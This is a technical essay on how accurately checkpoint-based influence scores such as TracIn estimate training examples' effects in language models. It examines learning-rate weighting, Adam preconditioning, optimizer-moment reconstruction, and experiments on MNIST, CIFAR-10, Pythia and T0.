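Between steps 1,000 and 2,000, the learning rate rises from 70% of its peak to the peak at step 1,430 and then barely changes, averaging 93.5% of the peak over the interval. Using the rate at step 2,000 makes the weight 7% too high, and using the rate at step 1,000 makes it 25% too low. Between steps 512 and 1,000, the rate nearly doubles, from 36% to 70% of the peak. Using $S_i$ avoids these errors.

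An own-interval score can still be wrong here if it uses the learning rate from the neighbouring checkpoint instead of the rate at the step itself. For a sequence used at step 600, the later checkpoint would give a rate of 70% of the peak, when the actual rate was 42%.

### How far the parameters move between checkpoints

For a fixed number of steps, the bound on the spacing error grows with the square of the learning rate. In Pythia's last interval, the learning rate is about a tenth of its peak, so the bound is about a hundredth of its value at the peak, and the worst-case relative error is about a tenth of its value there. This assumes that the gradients have the same length and are equally sensitive to parameter changes throughout training, which is unlikely to be exactly right.

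On the same assumption, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps gives too few near the peak learning rate and too many at the end. If EleutherAI had spread the 143 regular checkpoints evenly by summed step size, they would have been about 550 steps apart near the peak and about 5,500 apart at the end. Adding checkpoints to the original run would require replaying it, but a researcher with limited computing time can drop some of the late ones first. The researcher then needs to weight each remaining checkpoint by the summed step size of its new, wider interval.

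The approximation error may be largest just after warmup. The learning rate is very small for the first few hundred steps, and Pythia has ten checkpoints there. It has none between steps 1,000 and 2,000, where the learning rates sum to 2.7 times the total for the first 1,000 steps and the gradients are probably still changing quickly. Dahiya and Blondin's retrained Pythia-160M has a checkpoint every 50 steps over this interval, so it would be a good model for measuring the error.

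The size of an update depends on more than the schedule. EleutherAI's file sets gradient clipping at 1.0, which shortens any minibatch gradient longer than 1 to that length. In plain gradient descent, clipping would act like a further cut in the step size, probably most often early in training, when gradients are longest. Adam also complicates the relation between the learning rate and how far the parameters move.

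### Why to avoid the earliest checkpoints

Correct weights reduce the influence of the early checkpoints, but they don't necessarily make it small. A gradient product scales with the lengths of both gradients, so if each is ten times longer early in training, the product is 100 times larger. If the products at Pythia's first ten checkpoints after step 0 were 100 times larger than those at all later checkpoints, those ten would contribute about 10% of the total with the correct weights, 48% with each checkpoint weighted by its learning rate, and 87% with equal weights.

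Part of this early contribution is real, because much of a language model's total drop in loss happens near the start of training, and an accurate account of the drop should include it. But this contribution does little to identify which texts matter for a particular test example. A model that is still learning how common each word is will improve on almost any English text after training on almost any other. Its gradients are large and point in similar directions, so nearly every training example gets a high score.

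Early gradients also change quickly, so each early checkpoint closely approximates fewer of the steps around it. This supports the advice from Pruthi and colleagues to skip the fluctuating start of training and sample checkpoints where the loss falls steadily. They add that checkpoints from after the model has converged contribute little because their gradients are tiny, and that a score from the final model alone may be noisy.

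Applying this advice to a language-model run takes judgement. A model that sees most of its text once doesn't converge the way a small image classifier does after hundreds of passes, so its late gradients need not be tiny. Late checkpoints may still contribute little to the sum because the learning rate is low, but they may be useful. By then, the broad improvements that affect all text are mostly over, and the remaining differences between gradients may better separate relevant from irrelevant examples.

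The checkpoint weights that best account for the drop in loss may differ from those that best pick out relevant texts. Raising the weights on late checkpoints to find relevant texts is a choice that should be tested on that task. The resulting score no longer estimates how much each example lowered the loss.

For most questions about Pythia, it seems reasonable to leave out the checkpoints before step 1,000 and weight the rest by their summed step sizes. The score then describes the drop in loss from about step 1,000 onward. Someone studying a skill the model learns in its first few hundred steps should keep the early checkpoints, with their proper weights.

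### Evidence from the timing of training data

No published study seems to have compared these interval weights directly in a language-model run with warmup and decay. There is better evidence that an example's effect depends on when the run uses it. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) formalizes this with trajectory-specific leave-one-out, under which identical examples can have different values at different stages of training. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) tested this in a toy model by removing one example for a limited period, starting at different times. The removal had the largest effect around step 6,000, when the example's measured influence was also highest.

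The most useful large experiments test where in a training run to place valuable data. In *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025) measured the loss of fully trained models on each training batch, in the order the batches had been used. A dip in this curve marks a period whose data the final model retains well. They then trained 610-million-parameter models on 50 billion tokens, placing 5 billion tokens of code-heavy text in a different tenth of the run each time.

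In one set of runs, the learning rate fell to 1% of its peak after 70% of training. The best place for the code was before the fall, where the re-evaluation curve was lowest, even though loss on new batches kept improving afterward. The lowest part of the curve was also the best place under linear decay, both to a tenth of the peak and to zero.

Bergsma and colleagues use learning-rate decay to explain a result from Meta's Llama 3. Ending training on grade-school maths problems improved the 8-billion-parameter model's performance on the corresponding test, but not the 405-billion-parameter model's. The larger model's final stage lasted only about three steps, while the learning rate fell from 0.0000008 to zero, so it could learn little from the extra data. An influence estimate that weights all checkpoints equally would not account for this.

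Their explanation also involves weight decay, which shrinks most parameters slightly at every step. With a weight-decay strength of $\lambda$, the update at step $i$ enters the final parameters with the weight:

$$c_i=\eta_i\lambda\prod_{j=i+1}^{T}(1-\eta_j\lambda)$$

The first part is larger when the learning rate is high. The product is the fraction of the update that remains after all later shrinking. For Pythia-1B, with $\lambda=0.1$ and the peak rate from the configuration file, about 14% of an update made at the end of warmup remains at the end of training. For Pythia-70M, whose peak rate is four times as high, less than 0.1% remains. For Pythia-1B, the weight $c_i$ peaks around step 64,000, at about 2.5 times its value at the end of warmup and 3.5 times its value at the last step.

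These weights measure something different from $S_i$. An early update can lower the test loss a great deal but leave little behind in the final parameters. TracIn counts that drop when it happens, while $c_i$ describes how much of the update remains at the end of training. Even $c_i$ is incomplete, because the loss surface for a given batch shifts as training continues, and Bergsma and colleagues had to add a correction that discounts early updates further.

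### Late data and constant-then-decay schedules

Many developers now save their best data for the end of pretraining, when the learning rate is usually lowest. *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining* (2025) identifies a conflict between this data ordering and learning-rate decay. In experiments with 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on 30 billion tokens, adapting the training method to the data order raised average benchmark scores by 1.64% over random shuffling.

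*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports more than 250 runs testing the conflict. In the main experiments, a 630-million-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens of web text, then on another 21 billion that included a fixed amount of mathematical text. When the rate decayed throughout this second stage, mixing the mathematics into the web text earlier gave a lower final loss on mathematics than saving it all for the end, but saving it for the end was better when the rate stayed constant. The best results came from keeping the rate high after the mathematics entered and decaying it only over the last 10–40% of the remaining steps. This held in all 19 sets of runs that varied the length of the decay.

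Interval weights partly explain this reversal. Late text gets a small $S_i$ under decay and the same $S_i$ as any other text under a constant rate. But equal weights per step can't explain why late placement does better under a constant rate. That is probably because less web text follows to weaken what the model has learned, an effect that neither the dense sum nor the checkpoint sum includes.

The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller test with a similar result. The model's developers raised the share of curated data over the last 10% of training. This helped under a constant-then-decay schedule, which keeps the rate at its peak until a short final decay. Under a cosine schedule, the score was slightly lower with the extra curated data. The developers suspect that the rate was too low by then for the model to adapt, but with only four runs, the small difference under the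 cosine schedule could be noise.

Constant-then-decay schedules cause another problem for TracIn. According to *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), the loss falls much faster as soon as the decay starts, whereas under a cosine schedule the improvement slows towards the end. One explanation compares the loss surface to a river valley. At a high learning rate, the parameters bounce between the steep sides while moving downstream. Lowering the rate lets them settle towards the bottom, and the progress that the bouncing had hidden then shows up in the loss.

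Halving the learning rate can lower TracIn's estimate of the examples' influence even as the loss starts to fall. Suppose that at the constant rate, the first-order estimate predicts an average drop in loss of 1 unit per step, but curvature cancels it and the loss stays level. The predicted drop is proportional to the rate, and the curvature term is proportional to its square. Immediately after the rate halves, the predicted drop is 0.5 and the curvature term is 0.25, so the loss starts to fall by 0.25 per step. TracIn's estimate includes only the predicted drop, so it decreases from 1 unit per step to 0.5.

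Sampling more often where the loss falls fastest would add checkpoints during the decay, but the summed step sizes would still put most of the weight on the constant stage. More checkpoints can't correct the overstatement, because it is a first-order error. A researcher can detect it by comparing the predicted and actual drops in test loss separately for each stage. A much larger overstatement in the constant stage would make scores from the two stages hard to compare, even if every interval had the right weight.

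## How Adam changes the sum

Adam sets the size of each parameter's update using the ratio between two running averages, the Adam moments, rather than the current gradient alone. An influence sum for a model trained with Adam therefore needs a different product of gradients.

Let $\bar g_t$ be the average gradient over the minibatch at step $t$. Adam applies these rules to each parameter separately:

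$$m_t=\beta_1m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)\,\bar g_t,\qquad v_t=\beta_2v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)\,\bar g_t^{\,2}$$

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta_t\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

The first moment $m_t$ and second moment $v_t$ are running averages that track the gradient's recent direction and size. The decay rates $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ control how quickly old gradients fade from them. Both averages start at zero, so Adam divides them by $1-\beta_1^t$ and $1-\beta_2^t$ to get $\hat m_t$ and $\hat v_t$, a correction that matters only near the start of training. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. AdamW, a common variant, also applies weight decay by subtracting $\eta_t\lambda w_t$ at each step.

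### The preconditioned gradient product

An example $z$ in a minibatch of $b$ examples supplies $g_t(z)/b$ of the average gradient. A fraction $1-\beta_1$ of this contribution reaches the parameters at step $t$, a fraction $(1-\beta_1)\beta_1$ at the next step, and so on. These fractions sum to 1. If the second moment stays fixed and the whole contribution counts at step $t$, the loss on a test example $z'$ falls by about:

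$$\frac{\eta_t}{b}\,g_t(z')^\top P_t\,g_t(z)=\frac{\eta_t}{b}\sum_j\frac{g_{t,j}(z)\,g_{t,j}(z')}{\sqrt{\hat v_{t,j}}+\epsilon}$$

Here $j$ indexes the parameters, and $P_t$ is the preconditioner, a diagonal matrix with entries $1/(\sqrt{\hat v_{t,j}}+\epsilon)$. It applies only to the training gradient, because Adam rescales the update. The test gradient measures how the loss responds to that update, so it needs no rescaling. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, derive the same one-step term for a fixed preconditioner. Summing this term over every step that used $z$ gives an Adam version of the dense sum.

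The preconditioner can turn a helpful example into a harmful one. Take a model with two parameters:

| | First parameter | Second parameter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training gradient | 10 | 1 | |
| Test gradient | 1 | −5 | |
| Root second moment | 10 | 0.5 | |
| Contribution to the plain product | 10 | −5 | +5 |
| Contribution to the preconditioned product | 1 | −10 | −9 |

Gradient descent would mostly move the first parameter, which would lower the test loss. Adam divides the training gradient, (10, 1), by the square roots of the second moments, which gives (1, 2). The second parameter then moves twice as far as the first, and the test loss rises.

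Every entry of the preconditioner is positive, so no single parameter's contribution changes sign. The total can change sign only when some contributions are positive and others negative. An example's influence on itself is a sum of squares, so it stays positive under either formula. The original TracIn paper ranks examples by self-influence to find mislabelled images, so the preconditioner can change that ranking but not the sign of any score.

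Preconditioning also makes early checkpoints contribute less to the sum. In the earlier illustration, early gradients were ten times longer. Their root second moment would also be ten times larger, so the preconditioned product would be only 10 times larger instead of 100. The share of the sum from Pythia's first ten checkpoints would fall from about 10% to 1% with the correct interval weights, and from 87% to 41% with equal weights. Errors in the weights therefore matter less with preconditioning, but correct weights are still needed.

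### What the fixed-moment formula leaves out

The formula takes the second moment as given, although the example's own gradient is part of it. Liu and Li (2026), in *Finite-Horizon Input-Output Dynamics of Minibatch Perturbations in AdamW*, work out what happens when one minibatch gradient changes by an amount $\xi$. The first moment changes by exactly $(1-\beta_1)\xi$, while the second changes by:

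$$\delta v_t=(1-\beta_2)\,(2\,\bar g_t\,\xi+\xi^2)$$

An increase in the second moment shortens the parameter's steps until the increase fades. Suppose a parameter's gradient has been 1 for a long time, then rises to 1.1 for a single step. The extra 0.1 moves the parameter an extra $0.1\eta$ in total through the first moment, but it also shortens the steps by a total of about $0.1\eta$ through the second. The two effects nearly cancel because the length of Adam's steps doesn't depend on the size of a steady gradient. The fixed-moment formula includes only the first effect.

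The cancellation is weaker when the gradient is noisy. Successive gradients then partly offset each other in the first moment but not in the second, so the parameter's steps are already short and a larger second moment shortens them only slightly. The formula should therefore work best for parameters with noisy gradients. Where minibatch gradients consistently point the same way, it will tend to overstate the influence of examples that push in that direction.

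Momentum causes a timing error. With a first-moment decay of 0.9, 10% of an example's contribution reaches the parameters at the step that uses the example, 65% within ten steps and 90% within 22. The formula multiplies the whole contribution by the test gradient from the first step. This matters little if the test gradient changes slowly. But if test gradients in a language model change sign every ten steps or so, like the gradients in Lan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, part of the contribution will reach the parameters after the test gradient has changed sign.

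Gradient clipping, which the training program applies before the Adam update, adds another factor. It shrinks the contribution of every example in a clipped minibatch by the same proportion, so a sum that ignores clipping overstates these examples relative to those from unclipped steps. An example that lengthens the minibatch gradient without changing its direction has no effect at a clipped step, because clipping reduces the gradient to the same maximum length with or without that example.

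Weight decay doesn't depend on which examples are in the minibatch, so, as Ren and colleagues point out, it can't change the ranking of candidate examples at a given step. But it does move the parameters, so the examples' scores no longer add up to the total drop in test loss. Restoring the total requires a separate term, $\eta_t\lambda\,w_t\cdot g_t(z')$, that is not assigned to any example.

Ren and colleagues leave out the momentum from earlier minibatches for a similar reason. The momentum adds the same drift whichever candidate comes next, so a score without it is enough for choosing among candidates at one step. But a positive score doesn't guarantee that the loss fell at that step, because the drift may have outweighed the example's effect.

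### Optimizer memory and checkpoint spacing

A running average with decay rate $\beta$ averages over roughly the last $1/(1-\beta)$ steps. The decay rate for the first moment is usually 0.9. For the second moment, Adam's default is 0.999, but Pythia and many other language models were trained with 0.95.

| Decay rate | Approximate memory | Weight on gradients over 100 steps old | Weight on gradients over 1,000 steps old |
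|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 0.003% | Practically none |
| 0.95 | 20 steps | 0.6% | Practically none |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 90% | 37% |

At a Pythia checkpoint, the second moment reflects only the last few dozen minibatches. If the run used a sequence 500 steps earlier, the second moment at that step came from entirely different minibatches. The two second moments can still be close if the typical size of each parameter's gradient changes slowly, but sampling noise will leave some difference. For a parameter whose gradients are normally distributed around zero, the noise in the root second moment is about 11% with a decay of 0.95 and 1.6% with 0.999. Most of this noise should average out over millions of parameters.

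Rare tokens are a more serious problem. A language model's input embedding has a separate row of parameters for each token, and a row's gradient is zero at any step whose text doesn't contain that token. With a decay of 0.95, the root second moment falls to 0.6% of its former value after 200 such steps, so dividing by it gives the row about 170 times as much weight. In the actual run, the token's next appearance would have raised the second moment before the division, but a score that uses the second moment from a nearby checkpoint doesn't include this increase. Only very rare tokens are absent for 200 steps of two million tokens each, but they could produce extreme scores. Leaving out the input embedding, or setting a minimum for the second moment, would prevent this.

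An out-of-date preconditioner is a form of spacing error, so saving checkpoints more often reduces it if the checkpoints include the optimizer state. Leaving out the preconditioner is optimizer mismatch, which remains even with a checkpoint at every step.

Adam also affects how quickly the gradients computed at a checkpoint become outdated. In gradient descent, the parameters move more slowly as the gradients shrink. Under Adam, a parameter with a steady gradient moves by about $\eta$ per step regardless of the gradient's size, so small gradients late in training don't guarantee small movements between checkpoints. The parameters slow down mostly because the learning rate decays and because noise makes successive steps cancel.

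Liu and Li measured how long the effect of one minibatch takes to appear. They compared pairs of runs that started from the same state, differed in the gradient at one step and then used identical minibatches. In a simulated system with quadratic losses, the effect peaked about 6 steps after a disturbance to the parameters, about 16 steps after one to the first moment, and about 26 steps after one to the second moment.

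They repeated the comparison with two small CIFAR-10 networks, ranking minibatches by their largest effect on the loss over the next 12 steps. The exact effect after one step had rank correlations of 0.545 and 0.566 with this ranking, so even a perfect one-step score would have missed much of what happened over those steps. A linear model that followed the parameters and both Adam moments through the later steps reached 0.888 and 0.762.

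The same study includes Pythia models with 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters. After 500 steps of further training with AdamW, Liu and Li swapped in different minibatches and followed the loss for eight steps. The linear approximation correctly predicted whether the largest effect would raise or lower the loss in 65 of 72 cases. For these models, though, they obtained the approximation by rerunning the steps with much smaller disturbances. The result therefore shows that the response is close to linear over eight steps, but it doesn't test a formula for use on saved checkpoints.

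For Pythia's original checkpoints, momentum's delay of ten or twenty steps is small compared with the average gap of 500 steps between a sequence's use and the later checkpoint. In a run with a checkpoint every ten steps, the delay would be at least as long as the gap. Momentum then becomes one of the main remaining sources of error, and saving more checkpoints won't reduce it unless the formula tracks Adam's moments from step to step.

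### Rebuilding missing moments

The preconditioned product needs only the second moment, which takes about 4 gigabytes per checkpoint for Pythia-1B at four bytes per parameter. Many releases leave it out, in which case a researcher can re-estimate it from gradients at the checkpoint, replay some of the training, or do without it.

Re-estimation means holding the parameters at the checkpoint, computing the gradients of several minibatches, and averaging the squared gradients. Matching the noise level of Pythia's running average takes about 40 minibatches of the original size. Doing this at all 153 checkpoints after step 0 would take about as much computing as 6,100 training steps, or 4% of the original run. The minibatches don't have to be the original ones, so this works without the data order. If clipping was frequent, the researcher should clip these gradients too.

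The batch size matters because averaging 1,024 gradients removes most of the noise. The average squared gradient over single sequences is about 1,024 times the average over minibatches for a parameter whose gradients are mostly noise, but the two are nearly equal for a parameter whose gradient is similar across sequences. Squaring the gradients of single sequences would therefore distort the relative weights of the parameters as well as their overall scale. It takes less compute to estimate each gradient's mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ from a few hundred sequences and use $\mu^2+\sigma^2/b$, where $b$ is the batch size. This should be accurate for noisy parameters, but less so where the mean is small yet still matters.

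No one seems to have published a test of how well re-estimated moments match the originals. Pythia-1B would be a good model for one, since EleutherAI lists its optimizer states at all 154 checkpoints.

Replay can recover the moments at the step where the run used an example. A researcher who has the parameters but not the moments must first refill the running averages by holding the parameters at the checkpoint and processing the minibatches that came just before it. With a decay of 0.95, 100 minibatches are enough, but with 0.999 it takes about 3,000 to reach 95% of the full weight. Normal training can then resume from the checkpoint, which in Pythia takes up to another 1,000 steps to reach a given sequence. This is practical for a few passages, but covering every interval means repeating the whole run. Replay also needs the recorded data order and may not reproduce the original run exactly.

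Storage is another reason to compute scores during a replay. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) divides gradients into components and measures the influence of each, with an adjustment that makes Adam's update separable. It calculates these influences during a second training run because saving every component during the first would take too much disk space.

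For a new run, the simplest solution is to record the moments as training proceeds. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, describe a software library that does this without changes to the training code. It can save the moments before and after each update, which is enough to recover the minibatch gradient exactly:

$$\bar g_t=\frac{m_t-\beta_1m_{t-1}}{1-\beta_1}$$

Many attribution tools compress each gradient by multiplying it by a random matrix. This mixes the parameters together, which makes it impossible to apply the preconditioner afterwards. The library can instead keep a random subset of the original coordinates, such as 512 or 8,192 per layer, and record the moments only for those. Liu and colleagues used the library with the unmodified training program for a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, but only for a short period of further training on 512 sequences.

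Unlike the fixed-moment formula, the library's preconditioning formula updates both moments as if the single example were the whole minibatch, then uses the resulting Adam step as the example's direction. LESS, a method for selecting fine-tuning data, uses the same direction. This approach includes the example's effect on the second moment but can greatly exaggerate it. With Pythia's batch size of 1,024 and a decay of 0.95, a typical example would multiply a noisy parameter's second moment by about 52, and so shrink the step about sevenfold. In the real minibatch, one example would barely change the second moment. The exaggeration is much smaller for the small batches common in fine-tuning.

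The remaining option is to use plain or normalized gradients, which adds no overhead. Normalizing divides each gradient by its length so that examples with long gradients don't dominate the ranking, but it can't fix the relative weights of the parameters. In the two-parameter example, the normalized product is still positive at +0.10, while the preconditioned product is −9. Normalized scores also don't estimate a drop in loss, because they discard the size of each example's effect.

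### Whether TracInCP keeps its form

Pruthi and colleagues say two things about other optimizers. In their derivation, they note that the formula should change for methods such as Adam. In a later remark, they expect the practical form of TracInCP to remain the same across optimizers and learning-rate schedules. Both statements can be right if "form" means a weighted sum of gradient comparisons over checkpoints. With the summed step sizes $S_i$ as weights, the Adam version is:

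$$\frac{1}{bT}\sum_{i=1}^{k}S_i\;g_{t_i}(z')^\top P_{t_i}\,g_{t_i}(z)$$

If "form" means the plain dot product, the sign-flip example shows that the expectation fails. How often it fails in real models depends on how unequal the second moments are and how often large positive and negative contributions nearly cancel.

Ren and colleagues see less need for the correction. They study how learning from one token changes a model's confidence in another, and divide the effect into a direct part and a part that passes through the model's shared output layer. Adam changes the size of each part and can change the sign or ranking of pairs whose contributions are comparable. But it creates no new routes between parameters, so their account of the two parts still holds. They also cite results from LESS in which plain gradients gave most of the benefit of the Adam-based score.

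This is a reasonable defence of their own conclusions, which concern where the effects come from. It is less reassuring for someone using TracIn, because the score and the ranking are the result. The sign can also change when two contributions are not nearly equal. In the two-parameter example, the positive contribution is twice as large as the negative one, but the sign still flips because the preconditioner weights the second parameter 20 times as heavily as the first.

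Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, report a much larger problem with plain gradients. They use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that divides credit by averaging what each example adds to every possible subset of the others. In the abstract, they report a correlation of about 0.11 between plain-gradient scores and true contributions under Adam, and more than 0.99 for a version adapted to Adam. In the introduction, they also report 0.74 for plain gradients, so the size of the problem seems to depend on the comparison. The adapted method assumes a fixed optimizer state. If the reference contributions share that assumption, the 0.99 correlation does little to measure the errors from momentum and changing second moments.

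The same study estimated the value of each example by retraining on random subsets, once with gradient descent and once with Adam. The two sets of values had a correlation of only 0.06. Noise in the estimates could explain part of this, but the result suggests that an example's value depends on the optimizer as well as on the data. Deng and colleagues also treat optimizer mismatch as the main error in their group of config-level errors. They propose AdamW-influence, which traces the effect of a change in one gradient through both of AdamW's moment estimates to the end of training.

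A preconditioner can improve data selection without matching the optimizer. In *OptiSelect*, Fan, Abdollahpoorrostam and Jaggi (2026) derive a scoring rule for each of five optimizers. The rule for AdamW divides by the root second moment, and the rule for Sophia divides by an estimate of curvature. Lion's rule keeps only the signs of an average of past and current gradients, and Muon's comes from a procedure that makes an update equally strong in every direction. Fan et al. trained language models with 124 million and 720 million parameters, scoring twice as many sequences as each step needed and training on half of them. With AdamW and its own scoring rule, this lowered the loss on the target tasks by 0.119 and 0.104, respectively, compared with ordinary training for the same number of steps.

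A further experiment combined optimizers with each other's scoring rules. AdamW's rule worked best both under AdamW and under a version of Muon, where even plain gradients beat Muon's own rule. Each run used a single random seed, so the smaller differences may not be reliable. Dividing by the second moment may help selection only because it stops a few parameters with large gradients from dominating the score. Better results from a preconditioned score are therefore weak evidence that it describes the training run more accurately.

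## Small models traced at every step

Researchers can measure spacing error directly on a model small enough to save at every step. They compute the dense sum, recompute the scores with fewer checkpoints, and measure how much they change. Pruthi and colleagues did this in 2020 with a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. Later studies used larger models and compared influence scores with recorded loss curves, task performance, or retraining instead of the dense sum.

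### The MNIST comparison

Pruthi and colleagues tested the first-order approximation on a network with three hidden layers and 240,000 parameters, which classified 97.55% of the MNIST test images correctly. For each of 100 random test images, they compared the actual change in loss at every training step with the change predicted from the minibatch's gradient products. The actual and predicted changes had a Pearson correlation of 0.978.

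Besides hiding errors of scale, this correlation pools all the steps of the run, so the largest changes dominate it. Suppose a tenth of the steps change the loss 20 times as much as the others, with increases and decreases balanced in both groups. A formula that predicted the large changes perfectly but gave random numbers of the right typical size for the small ones would also have a correlation of 0.978. The result is good evidence that the formula is accurate at the steps where the loss changed most, but weaker evidence for the rest.

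Pruthi and colleagues then compared checkpoint sums with the dense sum, again for 100 test images. They plotted the correlations but reported only their ranking in the text. A single checkpoint from the middle of training agreed with the dense sum better than the last checkpoint did. Adding checkpoints improved the agreement, and checkpoints chosen for large drops in loss did better than the same number spaced evenly. They attributed this to the small gradients late in training.

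The advantage of loss-based selection makes sense because the examples' terms over any stretch of training add up to roughly the drop in test loss. The stretches where the loss falls fastest therefore contribute most to the dense sum, so it helps to have accurate gradients there.

But loss-based selection also changes how much each period of training counts. TracInCP doesn't account for the length of the interval between checkpoints, so placing several close together where the loss falls fast gives that period more weight. Some of the improvement may come from this extra weight rather than from better gradients, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Weighting each interval by its summed step sizes would keep only the benefit of better gradients, which may be smaller.

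The ranking of single checkpoints may not hold for language models, whose gradients can still be large late in training. The MNIST network classified 99.30% of its training images correctly by the end of training, so it had few errors left to produce large gradients. Even the 70-million-parameter Pythia model is nearly 300 times as large as the MNIST network.

### The effect of repeated passes

The MNIST run trained on each image many times, so a sum over widely spaced checkpoints looks more accurate there than it would in single-pass training. A simple model of the noise shows how large this effect can be.

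Fix a test example, and suppose that each training example's gradient product with it has a stable part and a part that fluctuates from step to step. Let $A$ be the variance of the stable part across training examples and $B$ the variance of the fluctuations. If the run uses each example $n$ times, the checkpoint sum has $k$ terms, and all the fluctuations are independent, the correlation between the dense sum and the checkpoint sum is:

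$$\rho=\frac{A}{\sqrt{(A+B/n)(A+B/k)}}$$

If we arbitrarily set $A=B$, the correlation is 0.91 with 140 uses of each example and five checkpoints. With one use of each example and Pythia's 153 checkpoints, it is only 0.70, and no number of checkpoints can raise it above 0.71. The gradients are equally noisy in both cases, but the correlation is lower with one use because the dense score then contains a single fluctuation, with no others to average it out.

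An own-interval score can do better if it captures part of that fluctuation. Let $c$ be the correlation between the fluctuations at the checkpoint and at the step that used the example. When $A=B$, the own-interval score's correlation with the dense score is $(1+c)/2$, so it beats the sum over 153 checkpoints if $c$ exceeds about 0.41. The MNIST experiment gives no estimate of $c$. A researcher could measure it by saving a checkpoint at every step for a short stretch of training and checking how quickly each example's gradient products stop resembling their earlier values.

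### Finding mislabelled images

Pruthi and colleagues also tested whether TracIn could find mislabelled images. They trained a model on correct labels, then changed the labels of 10% of the training images, giving each the wrong label to which this model assigned the highest probability. After training on the altered data, they ranked the images by self-influence, which is a training example's influence on itself. A mislabelled image should rank high because other images do little to help the model learn its wrong label.

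On MNIST, the dense sum found the mislabelled images faster than the checkpoint sum, but not by a large margin. The checkpoint sum used every 30th checkpoint, starting with the 20th. The model trained for 140 epochs, so this would be five checkpoints if one was saved per epoch.

Self-influence is an easy test for a sparse sum because it is never negative, so errors at different checkpoints can't change its sign. The score of one example on another adds up positive and negative terms, and a moderate error in each can reverse the result. The small margin on MNIST is therefore weak evidence about how well a few checkpoints identify the training examples behind a particular prediction.

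The CIFAR-10 experiment used a larger network, ResNet-56, and nine checkpoints, from epoch 30 to epoch 270. With 1,000 images per step, the checkpoints were 1,500 steps apart, farther than Pythia's. The first 20% of TracInCP's ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images. Influence functions and representer points each found less than half of them in the first 20% of their rankings. Influence functions, an older method, use the curvature of the loss at the end of training to estimate the effect of removing an example. Representer points explain a prediction by the similarity of examples in the network's last hidden layer.

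For this test, Pruthi and colleagues used only the gradients of the last layer. The gradient product for such a layer splits into two factors:

$$g(z)\cdot g(z')=\big(e(z)\cdot e(z')\big)\,\big(x(z)\cdot x(z')\big)$$

Here $x(z)$ is the layer's input for example $z$, and $e(z)$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output. For a standard classifier, $e(z)$ is the difference between the predicted probabilities and the label. In self-influence, these factors become the squared lengths of $e(z)$ and $x(z)$, so the score is high when the model assigns a very low probability to an image's label.

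This suggests why one late checkpoint isn't enough. The CIFAR-10 network ended with 99.6% accuracy on the altered training set, so it must have memorized nearly all the wrong labels, and $e(z)$ had become small even for mislabelled images. At earlier checkpoints, the network's predictions still disagreed with more of those labels. Including these checkpoints would help with this task whether or not their sum was close to the dense sum.

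Giving every checkpoint the same weight produced results similar to weighting by learning rate on CIFAR-10, and Pruthi and colleagues take this as support for ignoring the learning rate. The two sets of weights were very different because the learning rate fell by a factor of ten at epochs 90, 180 and 240. Learning-rate weights give the first three checkpoints about 90% of the total weight and the last three 0.6%, while equal weights give each group a third.

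Similar results from such different weights suggest either that the late gradients were too small to matter or that the same mislabelled images turn up under many weightings. Either way, the finding may not hold for a language model whose late gradients are still large, or for a task that requires scores between different examples.

**Differences between checkpoints.** Pruthi and colleagues ranked examples using individual checkpoints and counted the mislabelled images in the top 10% by their true class. There were more mislabelled deer and frogs with the checkpoint from epoch 30, and more mislabelled trucks with the one from epoch 150. They suggest that the network learned to identify different classes at different times. If so, using only one checkpoint changes which kinds of examples rank highest, as well as making the scores noisier.

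The original study also demonstrates the method on house prices, Wikipedia articles and ImageNet photographs, using three to ten checkpoints for each. Pruthi and colleagues present these as illustrations, not evaluations. For the Wikipedia articles, they removed misclassified training examples from the lists of opponents because these examples had large gradients, which made them strong proponents or opponents of many test examples. Examples with large gradients can dominate a ranking this way at any checkpoint spacing.

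### Predicting the loss curves of other runs

Guu and colleagues tested influence scores by using them to predict how a test example's loss would change during a new training run. For a score that only adds up influences, the predicted loss is the initial loss minus a fixed amount for each time the run uses a training example.

In their main experiment, Guu and colleagues fine-tuned T0, a language model with 3 billion parameters, using IA3, a method that trains only a small number of parameters. Each run made four passes over 64 examples drawn from a pool of 100. They used 20 runs to calculate the influences, two to tune settings and ten to test the predictions. They did this for COPA, in which the model chooses the more plausible next sentence, and RTE, in which it judges whether one sentence follows from another.

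The table gives the mean squared error of the predicted loss curves and the rank correlation between the predicted and actual final losses of the test examples.

| How the influences were calculated | COPA: error | COPA: rank correlation | RTE: error | RTE: rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient products at 10 checkpoints | 5.87 | 0.45 | 3.32 | 0.04 |
| Gradient products at every step | 5.79 | 0.47 | 3.73 | 0.03 |
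| Actual changes in loss | 2.51 | 0.79 | 3.10 | 0.54 |
| Actual changes in loss, allowing for order | 1.50 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

Using every step barely helped on COPA and slightly increased the error on RTE. Each run had only 64 steps, with four examples per step, so the experiment doesn't test intervals of 1,000 steps. If all ten checkpoints came from one run, they were about six steps apart. The every-step version also has the same visit-count problem as the ten-checkpoint version, so it doesn't compute the dense sum.

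Using actual changes in loss helped much more, especially with the ranking. Guu and colleagues attribute the gap to approximation error in the gradient-based estimates. These estimates assume plain gradient descent and a locally linear loss, and both assumptions could contribute to the error. The comparison also favours the actual losses because that version used regression to fit each example's influence to recorded loss changes, the same kind of data it later had to predict.

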